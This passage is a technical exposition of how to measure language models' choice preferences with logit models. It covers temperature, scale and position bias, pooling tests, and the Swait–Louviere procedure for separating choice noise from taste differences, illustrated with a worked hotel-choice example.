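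The models also failed a test of whether the same utilities hold when the available options change. In a logit model, the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on the other options, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the first two, and scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds between the first two stayed the same. The scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds.

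Other results were far more consistent. All twelve models favoured a portfolio that was better on both attributes, and rankings from separate menus seldom formed a cycle. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. The researcher needs to hold the scale constant, but it captures intensity, the less stable of the two.

### What noise means at temperature zero

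Many experimenters avoid random draws by setting the temperature to zero. The formula would then require division by zero, so the software usually takes the token with the highest score. Repeated answers to the same menu are usually nearly identical. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the scores can shift slightly if a provider processes a request alongside others, uses different numerical routines or updates the model. Such shifts change the choice only when A and B are almost tied.

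If the utility formula were perfect, a logit model fitted to these answers should fail. Suppose the assistant always takes the harbour view when it costs less than 60 dollars extra and never when it costs more. Doubling the weights on view and price makes every choice more probable under the model, and each further doubling does the same, so the likelihood has no maximum and the estimated scale grows without limit.

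In practice the estimates usually stay finite, because the model doesn't follow the formula exactly. On some menus it turns down a view for 45 dollars, and on others it accepts one for 70, perhaps because of a round number or an attribute that the researcher left out. The model would repeat each of these choices every time it saw the same menu, and they look random only when a simple formula is used to compare different menus.

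Mood's approximation for omitted variables extends to this case. If the misfit in the score gap has standard deviation $s$ and is unrelated to the attributes, the fitted coefficients are roughly

$$\theta \approx \kappa\beta\sqrt{\frac{3.29}{3.29\,\tau^2 + s^2}}$$

The first term under the fraction line is the noise from sampling, and the second is the misfit. With $s = 1$, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the square root from 0.88 to 1.81 instead of to infinity. At temperature zero, only the misfit remains, and a user condition with twice as much misfit has half the scale. (The regression on observed scores avoids this shrinkage because it is linear, so a researcher who can read the scores can tell a small $\kappa$ from a poor fit.)

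Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fitted a scale to choices that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made at five temperatures. In one task, the models chose among two to four insurance claims, with about 300 choices at each temperature. Claude's estimated scale was 71 at temperature zero and 53, 73, 71 and 55 at the four higher temperatures, which went up to 1.0. Helzner's method starts with a prior range of plausible scales that would keep any estimate finite, but the data narrowed that range to about a third of its original width.

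GPT-4o behaved more as the theory predicts. Its scale fell by about 25 for each unit of temperature, with a 90% interval from 7 to 52. Helzner found no clear trend for Claude, but calculated that the experiment could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or more, so temperature may still have had an effect. Temperature also influenced the written assessments of the claims on which the models based their choices, so the experiment did not isolate its effect on the final choice.

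Changing the temperature may affect trade-offs less than it affects the scale. Reusens and colleagues ran their hotel experiment at temperature zero and then ten times at 0.7. Willingness to pay was broadly similar at the two temperatures, although how much it varied across the ten runs depended heavily on the model.

At temperature zero, a difference in scale between two user conditions therefore means that the utility formula fits one condition less well. This would happen if the assistant looked for a swimming pool only when the user has children, even though its answers are equally reproducible for every user. Asking each question a hundred times would not help, because it would add copies of the same answers and make a chance difference look well established.

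### Judgments that no single utility can reproduce

A poor fit could mean that the researcher chose the wrong formula. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, largely rule out this explanation for the judgments they studied, because they let each item have any value. They asked six models to judge flights, apartments and hotels on behalf of a user with stated preferences. In some questions, the models estimated the most that the user would pay for an item. In others, they saw two priced offers and estimated how much the price of one would have to change to make the user indifferent.

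The two types of answer should agree. If the user would pay 300 dollars for one hotel and 200 for another, and the hotels cost 150 and 100, the first offers a surplus of 150 dollars and the second a surplus of 100. The user would therefore be indifferent if the first hotel cost 50 dollars more.

Ford and colleagues divide each answer into three parts: the value implied by the best-fitting set of utilities, a discrepancy from that value that persists across calls, and variation from one call to the next. Averaging over repeated calls reduces the variation but not the discrepancy. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. The questions formed nine groups, one for each combination of the three domains with three statements of preference. For five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the discrepancies in all nine groups were larger than call-to-call variation could explain. For Qwen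 3.6 27B, this was true of four groups.

The typical discrepancy was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. The hotel questions involved only three kinds of room, at prices of $100, $550 and $1,000, so the larger discrepancy for hotels may reflect this design. In direct comparisons of the two question types, the answers differed significantly in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13% of cases.

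These figures do not carry over directly to an experiment with A-or-B choices. The models had to state dollar amounts, and the largest conflicts arose between question types, whereas a choice experiment uses only one type. Within the paired-offer questions, Ford and colleagues compared direct answers with sums of smaller steps and generally found smaller discrepancies. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user at every price, and it has no human comparison group. Still, the results give good reason to expect persistent misfit in current models, even with a very flexible utility function. The researchers set no temperature for two of the models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so their $\tau$ was the provider's default.

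### Which influences act like a scale

An influence acts like a scale if it shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor. Small numerical shifts between calls do this approximately, as does omitting an attribute that is unrelated to the others. Paraphrasing has less predictable effects, as the results for Gemma and Ministral show. If a researcher mixes several wordings within one user condition, the differences between those wordings also add to the misfit.

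Position bias adds a constant to the score of one label, so it doesn't change the weights on the attributes if the choice model includes a term for it. If the researcher shuffles the options and leaves the term out, the bias acts much like a change in scale. Buchanan and Foster found that Qwen 3 14B scored the first option 1.38 higher on average. When the options are shuffled, the bias adds 1.38 to the utility difference half the time and subtracts it the other half. By Mood's approximation, this shrinks the coefficients to about 80% of their size. A user description that strengthens position bias would then seem to make the assistant more erratic.

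The bias mostly affects choices between options of similar value. When Buchanan and Foster swapped the positions of the two portfolios, the open-weight models never chose the same position both times in 1,260 pairs of menus where one portfolio was better on both attributes. They chose the same position in 14% of pairs with a real trade-off, and in 42% of pairs where the two portfolios had equal estimated utility. A constant bias would produce this pattern, because it changes the choice only when the difference in utility is small.

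But not every model had a constant bias. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option by 0.30 on one set of menus and the second by 0.97 on another. A single position term captures only the average bias, and the rest becomes noise. Showing every menu in both orders cancels the bias only to the extent that it is the same in both orders.

Lapses are answers unrelated to the attributes, as when a chooser occasionally picks at random. They put a floor and a ceiling on the choice probabilities, which a change in scale does not do. Suppose the assistant's weights are −0.8 for cost and 0.4 for quality, as they were for user A, but it answers at random 10% of the time. If the higher-quality hotel costs 10 dollars more and has 10 more points of quality, the probability of picking it falls from 0.96 to 0.91. If it costs 20 dollars more and has 2 more points, the probability rises from 0.31 to 0.33.

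Solving for the weights from these two menus gives −0.66 and 0.30. A point of quality seems to be worth 4.60 dollars instead of 5, although the assistant's tastes are the same. Lapses can therefore look like a small difference in values unless the researcher estimates the lapse rate together with the weights. The open-weight models made no mistakes on one-sided menus, which suggests that lapses are rare when the menus are simple. Researchers can also create lapses by counting unreadable answers as choices of A, whereas Helzner recorded them as missing. How these answers are counted matters for a model like Llama 3.1 70B, which gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than the two labels.

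Some software settings distort probabilities in a similar way. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. With a limit of 0.9, an option with a probability of 0.92 becomes certain, while one with a probability of 0.85 stays at 0.85. No change of scale has this effect, so Buchanan and Foster switched the limit off.

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning. A different word early on can lead to a different argument, and the scores for A and B depend on that argument. The scale is then no longer simply $\kappa/\tau$, because much of the randomness enters before the model reaches the answer.

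Buchanan and Foster asked four open-weight models to reason before choosing. The measured $\kappa$ rose for all of them, from 0.039 to 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.31 to 0.61 for Qwen 3 8B, but only from 0.25 to 0.26 for Gemma 2 9B. Risk aversion fell by nearly half in two of the models and rose by about a quarter in the other two. Position bias became stronger in all four, and in Qwen 3 8B it switched from the first option to the second. Reasoning made the choices more consistent overall, but it also changed the trade-offs. If an assistant reasons at length for one user and answers another immediately, both its scale and its trade-offs may differ between the two users.

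## How does a pooling test work, and what does a rejection show?

A pooling test checks whether one set of parameters can describe the data from several groups. The researcher fits one model to all the data and a separate model to each group, then compares how well they fit. The separate models always fit at least as well as the pooled model, because each group gets its own best-fitting coefficients. They usually fit slightly better even when the groups are identical, because they also fit the random variation in each sample. The test therefore needs a threshold for how much improvement could be due to chance.

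### Chow's test for linear regressions

The best-known version goes back to Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*. In a linear regression the outcome is a number instead of a choice, and the misfit is the sum of squared residuals $S$, where a residual is the gap between the observed and the predicted outcome. For two groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ observations and $K$ coefficients, the statistic is

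$$F = \frac{(S_{\text{pooled}} - S_1 - S_2)/K}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n_1 + n_2 - 2K)}$$

The numerator is the average reduction in misfit per extra coefficient, and the denominator estimates the error variance. If the groups share their coefficients, $F$ should be close to 1.

With an open-weight language model, the researcher can apply this test directly by regressing the gap between the scores for A and B on the attributes. Suppose there are 50 menus under each of two user conditions and three coefficients: position bias, price and view. The squared residuals sum to 120 in the pooled regression and to 40 and 60 in the separate ones. Then $F = (20/3)/(100/94) \approx 6.3$, which exceeds the 5% threshold of about 2.7, so the researcher rejects the hypothesis that the coefficients are equal across the two conditions.

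Chow also covered the case where the second group is too small to fit its own regression. With a single new observation, the test checks whether that observation falls inside the prediction interval of the first group's regression. According to the encyclopedia article *Chow Test*, students in the 1960s found his paper hard to understand, and the test became popular only after Franklin Fisher showed in 1970 that all its forms were ordinary F tests. The test is commonly used to look for a break in a time series at a known date and to check whether variables affect subgroups of a population differently, according to EPFL Graph Search, a reference site.

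The test assumes that the errors are independent and have the same variance in both groups. If one group has noisier errors, the test may reject too often or too seldom, depending on which group is larger. In a linear regression, though, unequal noise doesn't bias the coefficients. In a logit model it changes the coefficients themselves, and a better threshold can't repair that. (Regressing on scores is only a partial escape. A change in $\kappa$, the factor that converts utility into score, still multiplies all the weights, so a rejection there need not reflect tastes either.)

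### The same comparison for choices

For choices, the log-likelihood replaces the squared residuals. With $G$ groups, the statistic is

$$LR = -2\left(\ell_{\text{pooled}} - \sum_{g=1}^{G} \ell_g\right)$$

where $\ell_{\text{pooled}}$ is the log-likelihood of the pooled model and $\ell_g$ that of the separate model for group $g$. If the coefficients are equal and the samples are large, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with $K(G-1)$ degrees of freedom.

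The degrees of freedom are the number of extra coefficients in the separate models. Those models have $K$ coefficients for each of $G$ groups, or $KG$ in all, and the pooled model has $K$, so the difference is $K(G-1)$. When the groups are identical, each extra coefficient still raises the statistic by about 1 on average, because it fits random variation in the data. Two identical groups with two coefficients each should therefore give a value of around 2, and in 5% of cases they give more than 5.99.

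The degrees of freedom in a pooling test are easy to miscount. Greene's set of computer exercises, *Discrete Choice Modeling*, includes a test of whether men and women have the same preferences among shoe brands. The model has four coefficients. Fitting it separately to men and women gives eight, and subtracting the pooled model's four leaves four degrees of freedom, for a 5% threshold of 9.49. The code instead uses eight degrees of freedom, for a threshold of 15.51, so it would fail to reject equal preferences for any statistic between the two thresholds.

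The formula also assumes that every coefficient can be estimated in every group. *A Self Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling* (Koppelman and Bhat, 2006) gives the example of an income group in which nobody owns a car. The effect of owning a car can't be estimated from that group's data, so its model has one fewer coefficient. This problem shouldn't arise when every user condition has the same menus.

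A researcher can also pool only some of the coefficients. If the choice model includes a term for position bias, a user description that only strengthens this bias can cause a rejection. To test the attributes alone, the researcher can let the position term differ between conditions in both the pooled and unpooled models, which leaves $(K-1)(G-1)$ degrees of freedom.

### Two users with the same values

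The three users from the earlier example show what the test detects. The assistant gives up 5 dollars per point of quality for both A and B, but its choices for B are noisier. For C, it gives up only 3.75 dollars per point. Suppose the researcher collects 1,000 choices per menu for each user, and the choices match the predicted proportions exactly.

In menu 1, the assistant picks the better hotel for A with probability 0.69, and in menu 2 with probability 0.31. Each menu therefore contributes $1{,}000 \times (0.69 \ln 0.69 + 0.31 \ln 0.31) \approx -619$ to the log-likelihood of A's separate model. The same method gives the log-likelihoods of the other models.

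| Model | Cost coefficient | Quality coefficient | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | −0.80 | 0.40 | −1,238.24 |
| B alone | −0.40 | 0.20 | −1,347.08 |
| C alone | −0.80 | 0.30 | −1,255.74 |
| A and B pooled | −0.59 | 0.30 | −2,603.54 |
| A and C pooled | −0.80 | 0.35 | −2,505.15 |

For A and B, the separate log-likelihoods add up to −2,585.32. The statistic is −2 × (−2,603.54 + 2,585.32), or about 36.4. With two coefficients and two groups, the test has two degrees of freedom and the threshold is 5.99. If the coefficients were equal, a value this large would occur about once in 80 million experiments.

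The test correctly rejects the pooled model, since A's coefficients are twice as large as B's. But the pooled model has the correct trade-off for both users: 0.30 divided by 0.59 is about a half, or 5 dollars a point. The model fails because it predicts that the assistant picks the better hotel 64% of the time in menu 1 and 36% in menu 2, which is too erratic for A and too consistent for B.

For A and C, the statistic is 22.3, again well above the threshold. This time the pooled model's trade-off, about 4.36 dollars a point, is wrong for both users. Yet the statistic is smaller than it was for A and B, even though the assistant's values are the same for those two users. Anyone who ranked pairs of users by this statistic would wrongly conclude that the assistant's values differ more between A and B than between A and C.

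When all three users are tested together, the statistic is 65.6 on four degrees of freedom, against a threshold of 9.49. A reader cannot tell from this number that two of the users share the same trade-off.

The statistic also grows in proportion to the number of choices. With 100 choices per menu instead of 1,000, the same proportions for A and B would give 3.6, and the researcher would not reject. With 100,000, a difference in noise far too small to matter in practice would lead to a rejection. This matters for language models because additional answers are cheap. (The chi-squared threshold also assumes that the choices are independent, which is doubtful when the same model answers the same menu many times.)

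### Interactions and the Wald test

The researcher can get the same answer from a single model with interaction terms. Let $D$ be 1 for choices made for user B and 0 for those made for A. The utility of hotel $j$ is then

$$V_j = \theta_c\,\text{cost}_j + \theta_q\,\text{quality}_j + \delta_c\,(D \times \text{cost}_j) + \delta_q\,(D \times \text{quality}_j)$$

The $\delta$'s are the differences between B's coefficients and A's, so the coefficients are equal when both $\delta$'s are zero, which is the hypothesis being tested. This model is equivalent to the two separate ones, so comparing its log-likelihood with the pooled model's again gives 36.4. Dufour (1980), in *Dummy variables and predictive tests*, similarly treats Chow's comparison of two regressions as a test on the coefficients of one larger regression.

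A Wald test needs no pooled fit. It measures how far the estimated differences are from zero, relative to their uncertainty:

$$W = d^{\top}(V_A + V_B)^{-1}d, \qquad d = \hat\theta_B - \hat\theta_A$$

Here $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the covariance matrices of the two sets of estimates, which software prints after each fit. They contain the squared standard errors and measure how errors in different coefficients vary together. Greene's exercise computes the test this way, subtracting one list of coefficients from the other and adding the matrices. The threshold is the same as for the likelihood-ratio test. In the example, $W$ is 36.2 for A and B and 22.2 for A and C, so the two methods agree closely, as they should in large samples.

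The likelihood-ratio version is the simplest when the researcher has all the data, because it needs only the log-likelihoods from $G+1$ ordinary fits. It is also safer when choices are almost deterministic, because the standard errors can then grow faster than the coefficients, and a Wald test may miss a large difference. The Wald version is useful when only the fitted coefficients and their covariance matrices are available, for instance from another laboratory. It also works for linear regressions with unequal error variances, since each group has its own covariance matrix. Croissant describes a third option, the score test, which needs only the pooled fit and helps when the more flexible model is hard to estimate.

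Interactions also show each difference separately. Rossi and Bhat (2014), in *Guide for Travel Model Transfer*, describe using them to compare two regions, with t-statistics to show which coefficients differ and a likelihood-ratio test to assess them together. They consider the ability to test individual coefficients the method's advantage, but caution that the test is strict and needs high-quality data collected consistently in both regions. Noise can also mislead these individual tests, and here it again makes the pair with identical values look more different. Between A and B, whose values are identical, both interactions are 5.7 standard errors from zero. Between A and C, whose values differ, the cost interaction is zero and the quality interaction is only 2.8 standard errors from zero.

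The joint statistic for A and C, 22.2, is much larger than the square of 2.8 because it accounts for the correlation between the errors in the two coefficient estimates, which separate t-tests ignore. A sample that overstates the weight on quality usually overstates the dislike of cost as well. A lower weight on quality with the same dislike of cost is therefore harder to explain by chance than the quality estimate alone suggests.

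### What a rejection establishes

Because a logit coefficient is the product of scale and taste, a rejection shows only that this product differs between at least two groups for at least one attribute. The cause can be a difference in taste, a difference in choice noise, or both. As A and B show, the test can reject even when tastes don't vary, although Bierlaire, in *Likelihood ratio test*, calls it a test of taste variations, and Koppelman and Bhat use almost the same term.

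Passing the test is more informative than failing it in one respect, because if all coefficients are equal across groups, so are all trade-off ratios, whatever the scale. The scale and the tastes could still have changed by factors that cancel exactly, but the rate at which the model trades cost for quality would be the same. However, a small experiment passes easily, so the researcher has to show that the estimates were precise enough to detect a difference that matters.

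Even when a rejection does reflect a difference in tastes, it doesn't show which tastes differ. Koppelman and Bhat applied the test to 5,029 journeys to work in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their model has 26 coefficients and predicts whether a commuter drives alone, shares a car, takes public transport, cycles or walks. Separate models for men and women gave a statistic of 86.2 on 26 degrees of freedom, against a 5% threshold of 38.9. Separate models for households with at most one car and households with more gave 196.4.

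Koppelman and Bhat list women's much lower sensitivity to cost as one of the differences between the sexes, with coefficients of −0.044 for women and −0.064 for men. Their reported t-statistics imply a standard error of about 0.021 for the difference, roughly as large as the difference. The overall rejection is overwhelming, but it does not support this particular claim.

The coefficient on time spent walking or cycling is −0.070 for women and −0.025 for men, a gap of nearly four standard errors. But the coefficient on time outside the vehicle, which the model divides by the length of the trip, is only half as large for women as for men. A difference in noise alone would have multiplied both coefficients by the same factor, so women and men probably did weigh these kinds of time differently. The evidence for this is the pattern of the coefficients, because a difference in noise could have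 produced the figure of 86.2 by itself.

### Whether a travel model fits another city

Transport researchers had a practical reason to compare coefficients across groups, because a city could avoid an expensive travel survey if a model fitted elsewhere also described its own residents. Watson and Westin (1975), in *Transferability of disaggregate mode choice models*, were among the first to study the question for models of individual choices. Fox and Hess (2009) write that researchers recognised its importance as soon as such models came into use, but later largely forgot it.

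Early results were mixed. According to the National Academies' *Airport Ground Access Mode Choice Models* (2008), a 1976 study suggested that models of the journey to work might transfer fairly well, but the results of a more detailed study in 1977 were not encouraging for transfers between regions. In *Specification, Transferability and the Effect of Data Outliers in Modeling the Choice*, Talvitie and Kirshner (1978) used logit models with data from Washington, Minneapolis–St. Paul and the San Francisco area, where the data covered periods before and after the BART rail system opened. They concluded that the coefficients did not carry over within a region, between regions or over time, though they called some of their findings contradictory.

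Cities differ in prices as well as in tastes and noise. This matters because, as Horowitz (1983) warns, choice models are highly sensitive to a wrong formula for utility. If an extra dollar matters less on an expensive trip than on a cheap one, a model with a single weight per dollar will return different coefficients in a cheap city and an expensive one, even if their residents are alike. An experiment avoids this problem by showing the same menus under every user condition. Even if the formula is wrong, identical behaviour will then produce identical coefficients, apart from sampling error.

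Planners also found that a rejected model could predict well. Rossi and Bhat describe a study of household trips in Baltimore, Minneapolis–St. Paul and Washington. Statistical tests rejected equality between two parts of each urban area, but the transferred models predicted about as well as local ones. A comparison of Tel Aviv and Haifa gave a similar result for total trips. Both studies modelled how many trips people make rather than which option they choose, but in choice models too, a significant difference in coefficients may have little effect on the forecasts a planner needs.

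A borrowed model can also predict poorly even when its trade-off is right. Rossi and Bhat describe a transfer index that compares a borrowed model with a locally fitted one. The index is 1 if the borrowed model fits as well as the local one and 0 if it fits no better than a model that ignores the attributes and predicts only the overall shares. For user B, the overall share of the better hotel is 50%, which gives a log-likelihood of −1,386.3. A's coefficients give −1,384.3 and B's own give −1,347.1, so the index is 2.0/39.2, or 0.05. A's model has exactly the right trade-off, but it is almost useless for predicting the assistant's choices for B because it is far too confident.

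This gives a planner good reason not to use A's model unchanged, and the cause of the mismatch hardly matters. But halving both of A's coefficients would raise the index from 0.05 to 1. Rossi and Bhat advise planners to transfer a whole model and check whether its parameters need rescaling for the new region.

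## How does the Swait–Louviere procedure separate noise from values?

Halving A's coefficients turned an almost useless model of the assistant's choices for B into a perfect one. The Swait–Louviere procedure tests for differences in trade-offs using the same operation. It rescales all of one group's coefficients by a single multiplier, which is free to vary, and checks whether the groups still differ. If they do, the trade-offs differ; otherwise, choice noise alone can account for any difference the ordinary pooling test found.

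### From travel surveys to a general test

The method comes from transport research, where planners wanted to combine records of actual trips with survey data. The records show how people behave, but price and travel time often rise and fall together in them. A survey can present menus of invented trips and vary each attribute separately, so it measures trade-offs better, but its choice noise may differ from that of real trips.

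Bradley and Daly, in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, trace the solution to Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), who fitted one model to both kinds of data. The model used the same taste parameters for both sources and estimated the scale of one relative to the other. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa's program handled choices between two options. Bradley and Daly then found a way to do the same with existing logit software and any number of options. They got almost identical results on the Dutch travel data that Morikawa had used.

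According to Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, one of Morikawa's later studies combined actual choices between rail and car in the Netherlands with survey answers about the same journeys. The coefficients from the two sources were proportional within sampling error, and the estimated scale of the survey answers was 0.27 times that of the actual choices. Hensher and colleagues take this to mean that the error variance was about four times as large in the survey. But the scale is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so the standard deviation was about four times as large and the variance about fourteen times as large.

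Swait and Louviere adapted this method of combining data sets to compare them. In 1993 they knew of no marketing article that properly tested whether two logit models had equal taste parameters, equal scales or both, so they proposed a simple test that ran on standard software. The test can compare two surveys, two cities, or a language model's choices under two user conditions.

### Three models and two comparisons

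The procedure adds one model to the two that the ordinary pooling test uses. In this scale-adjusted pooled model, all groups have the same taste parameters but each group $g$ has its own scale:

$$V_{jg} = \lambda_g(\beta_1 x_{1j} + \beta_2 x_{2j} + \dots)$$

Only ratios of scales affect the fit, so the researcher chooses any one group as the reference and sets its scale to 1. If the reference were B instead of A, the scale ratio would be 2 instead of 0.5 and the taste parameters would be half as large, but the log-likelihood would be the same.

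With $K$ coefficients and $G$ groups, the three models have the following numbers of parameters.

| Model | What the groups share | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | nothing | $KG$ |
| Scale-adjusted pooled model | tastes | $K + G - 1$ |
| Pooled model | tastes and scale | $K$ |

The researcher then proceeds as follows.

1. Fit a separate model to each group and add up the log-likelihoods.
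2. Fit the scale-adjusted pooled model to all the data.
3. Fit the pooled model to all the data.
4. In stage one, test whether tastes are equal, leaving the scales free, by comparing the scale-adjusted pooled model with the separate models. If the test rejects equal tastes, stop.
5. Otherwise, go on to stage two and test whether the scales are equal too, by comparing the pooled model with the scale-adjusted one.

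The two statistics are

$$LR_1 = -2\left(\ell_{\text{scaled}} - \sum_{g=1}^{G}\ell_g\right), \qquad LR_2 = -2\left(\ell_{\text{pooled}} - \ell_{\text{scaled}}\right)$$

Adding the two statistics cancels $\ell_{\text{scaled}}$ and leaves the statistic of the ordinary pooling test. The procedure therefore splits that statistic into the part that rescaling removes and the part that remains.

Subtracting the parameter counts gives the degrees of freedom. Stage one has $KG - (K + G - 1) = (K-1)(G-1)$, and stage two has $(K + G - 1) - K = G - 1$. The total is $K(G-1)$, as in the ordinary test. Stage one has $(K-1)(G-1)$ because $K$ coefficients contain $K-1$ independent trade-off ratios, and equal tastes require each ratio in the other $G-1$ groups to match the reference group's. With a single attribute, stage one has zero degrees of freedom, so it cannot reject equal tastes.

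$K$ is the number of coefficients, not the number of attributes. In an example from a handbook by Sawtooth Software, which makes survey software, a model with a four-level attribute, a three-level attribute, a price and an option to choose nothing has seven coefficients. The four-level attribute needs three and the three-level attribute needs two, because one level of each serves as the baseline for the others. The price and the option to choose nothing need one each.

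Hensher and colleagues would leave constants, such as the one for choosing nothing, out of the test, because a constant picks up the average effect of whatever the researcher did not measure. The term for position bias is a constant of this kind, so each group gets its own in all three models, as in the ordinary pooling test, and $K$ excludes it.

Published degrees of freedom don't always match the formula. Hensher and colleagues give $K-1$ for two data sources, which does match. Bradley and Daly compared eight groups in three experiments with six, five and seven coefficients, so stage one should have $7(K-1)$ degrees of freedom, or 35, 28 and 42. They print 36, 30 and 42, which is $6K$ and is correct only when $K=7$. Their test statistics were so large that the error made no difference.

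Miscounting the degrees of freedom can matter in a small experiment. With two groups, adding the scale ratio to the parameter count instead of subtracting it gives $K+1$ instead of $K-1$. For a model with only cost and quality, that raises the 5% threshold from 3.84 to 7.81.

The order of the stages matters because the estimated multiplier is a ratio of scales only if tastes are equal. The software will find a best-fitting multiplier for any two sets of coefficients, even if no multiplier could reconcile them. A rejection in stage one does not prove that tastes differ. Hensher and colleagues mention that differences in the available options or in the rule by which people choose could also explain it. Showing the same menus under every user condition rules out differences in the available options, but not in the choice rule.

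Running two tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the groups are identical and both stages use the 5% level, the researcher will report some difference in nearly 10% of experiments. Using the 2.5% level in each stage lowers this to about 5%.

### Finding the scale ratio

Ordinary logit software has no setting for a scale ratio, but the researcher can supply one by rescaling the data. Multiplying all of B's attributes by 0.5 is equivalent in the formula to multiplying B's coefficients by 0.5. The researcher therefore runs a grid search, fitting an ordinary logit model for each of many multipliers and keeping the multiplier that gives the highest log-likelihood. For A and B in the hotel example, with 1,000 choices per menu for each user, four trial values are enough to show the pattern.

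| Trial scale ratio for B | Log-likelihood of the pooled fit |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2,594.4 |
| 0.50 | −2,585.3 |
| 0.75 | −2,591.2 |
| 1.00 | −2,603.5 |

The last row is the ordinary pooled model, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The row for 0.50 is the scale-adjusted pooled model. In pseudocode, the whole procedure for two groups is:

```
LL_A = log-likelihood of a logit fitted to A's choices
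LL_B = log-likelihood of a logit fitted to B's choices

for each trial value s from 0.05 to 5 (including 1):
    multiply every attribute in B's menus by s
    fit one logit to A's data and the rescaled B data
    LL[s] = its log-likelihood

scale_ratio = the s with the highest LL[s]
repeat with a finer grid around scale_ratio
LL_scaled = LL[scale_ratio]
LL_pooled = LL[1]

stage_one = -2 * (LL_scaled - LL_A - LL_B)
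if stage_one > chi-squared threshold with K-1 degrees of freedom:
    report different tastes and stop

stage_two = -2 * (LL_pooled - LL_scaled)
if stage_two > chi-squared threshold with 1 degree of freedom:
    report equal tastes and different scales
else:
    report no detectable difference
```

If this code included a position term shared by both users, the column that marks the first-listed hotel would have to be multiplied along with the attributes. Multiplying that column would make no difference to the fit if each user had a separate term.

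The grid search is easy to check but has two drawbacks. The last logit fit treats the scale ratio as known, so its standard errors are somewhat too small. Each additional group also adds another scale ratio to search over. Three groups have two ratios, and trying 100 values of each would take 10,000 fits.

Direct maximum likelihood avoids both problems by estimating the tastes and the scale ratios together. A common version, the heteroskedastic logit, makes the logarithm of the scale depend on the group:

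$$\ln \lambda_g = \gamma D_g$$

Here $D_g$ is 1 for B and 0 for A. The logarithm keeps the scale positive, and $\gamma = 0$ means equal scales. The estimate of $\gamma$ is $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69, with a standard error of 0.13, so B's scale is estimated at 0.5 times A's, with a 95% interval from about 0.39 to 0.64.

A Wald test of $\gamma = 0$ gives a statistic of about 29, while a Wald test of $\lambda = 1$, which is the same hypothesis, gives about 60. The results differ because the Wald statistic depends on how the researcher writes the parameter. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 36.4 either way, so it is the safer choice for stage two.

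Scale can also vary with things other than the group, such as a menu's position in a sequence. In a survey for Dutch Railways that Bradley and Daly analysed, 234 people each chose between pairs of train services about 13 times. With the scale of the second choice set to 1, the scale fell to roughly 0.6 by the tenth choice and 0.24 from the fifteenth onwards, which suggests that people chose less carefully as they tired. Adding fourteen scale factors, one for each position other than the second, raised the log-likelihood by 56. This gave a test statistic of 112, above the threshold of 23.7. The first choice had a scale of 3.4, but only because one of the two services was plainly better.

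### The nested-logit device

Before software could estimate a scale ratio directly, Bradley and Daly obtained one from a nested logit program. A nested logit model groups similar options into nests. For each nest, it takes the logarithm of the sum of $e^V$ over the options inside and multiplies the result by a nest parameter $\theta$. With only one option in the nest, the logarithm is just $V$, so the nest contributes $\theta V$. The researcher can therefore put each of B's hotels in its own nest, give all these nests the same $\theta$, and leave A's hotels outside any nest. Here the nests serve only to multiply B's utilities by $\theta$, which is the scale ratio.

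Programs differ in whether they multiply or divide by the nest parameter, which makes published results easy to misread. Hensher and Louviere, in *A Comparison of Elasticities Derived from Multinomial Logit, Nested Logit and Heteroscedastic*, combined survey answers and actual journeys to work in six Australian cities. The survey's taste parameters fit the actual journeys best when multiplied by 0.475, so the journey data were about twice as noisy as the survey data. In their nested logit model, the parameter is set to 1 for actual journeys and ranges from 0.40 to 0.56 for the survey. If these were scales, the survey would be the noisier source, which contradicts the first result.

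The coefficients resolve the contradiction. In the nested model, both sources share a cost coefficient of −0.283. Dividing it by 0.51, the value reported for driving alone in the survey, gives −0.555, close to the −0.548 that the survey gives by itself. Multiplying would give −0.144. The reported values are therefore inverse scales, and both methods agree that the actual journeys were noisier. (Morikawa's Dutch data pointed the other way, so a researcher can't assume in advance which source is noisier.)

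How a program normalises the nests can change the fit. Hensher and Greene (1999), in *Specification and Estimation of Nested Logit Models*, modelled how 210 travellers between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne chose among plane, car, train and bus. They fixed the scale at either the lower or the upper level of the tree, a choice many analysts assumed was arbitrary. When both nests had the same parameter, the log-likelihood was −190.18 under either normalisation. When the parameters could differ but the options still shared coefficients, the two versions were different models, with log-likelihoods of −184.31 and −188.43. Adding artificial nodes to the tree restores consistency. A heteroskedastic logit avoids the problem because its scale factor is explicit.

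### The three users again

The ordinary pooling test gave a larger statistic for A and B, who share a trade-off of 5 dollars a point, than for A and C, whose trade-offs are 5 and 3.75 dollars a point. The two-stage test gives the larger statistic for A and C.

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, separate models | −2,585.32 | −2,493.98 |
| Log-likelihood, scale-adjusted pooled model | −2,585.32 | −2,504.83 |
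| Log-likelihood, pooled model | −2,603.54 | −2,505.15 |
| Best-fitting scale ratio | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Stage one (threshold 3.84) | 0 | 21.7 |
| Stage two (threshold 3.84) | 36.4 | 0.6, not tested |

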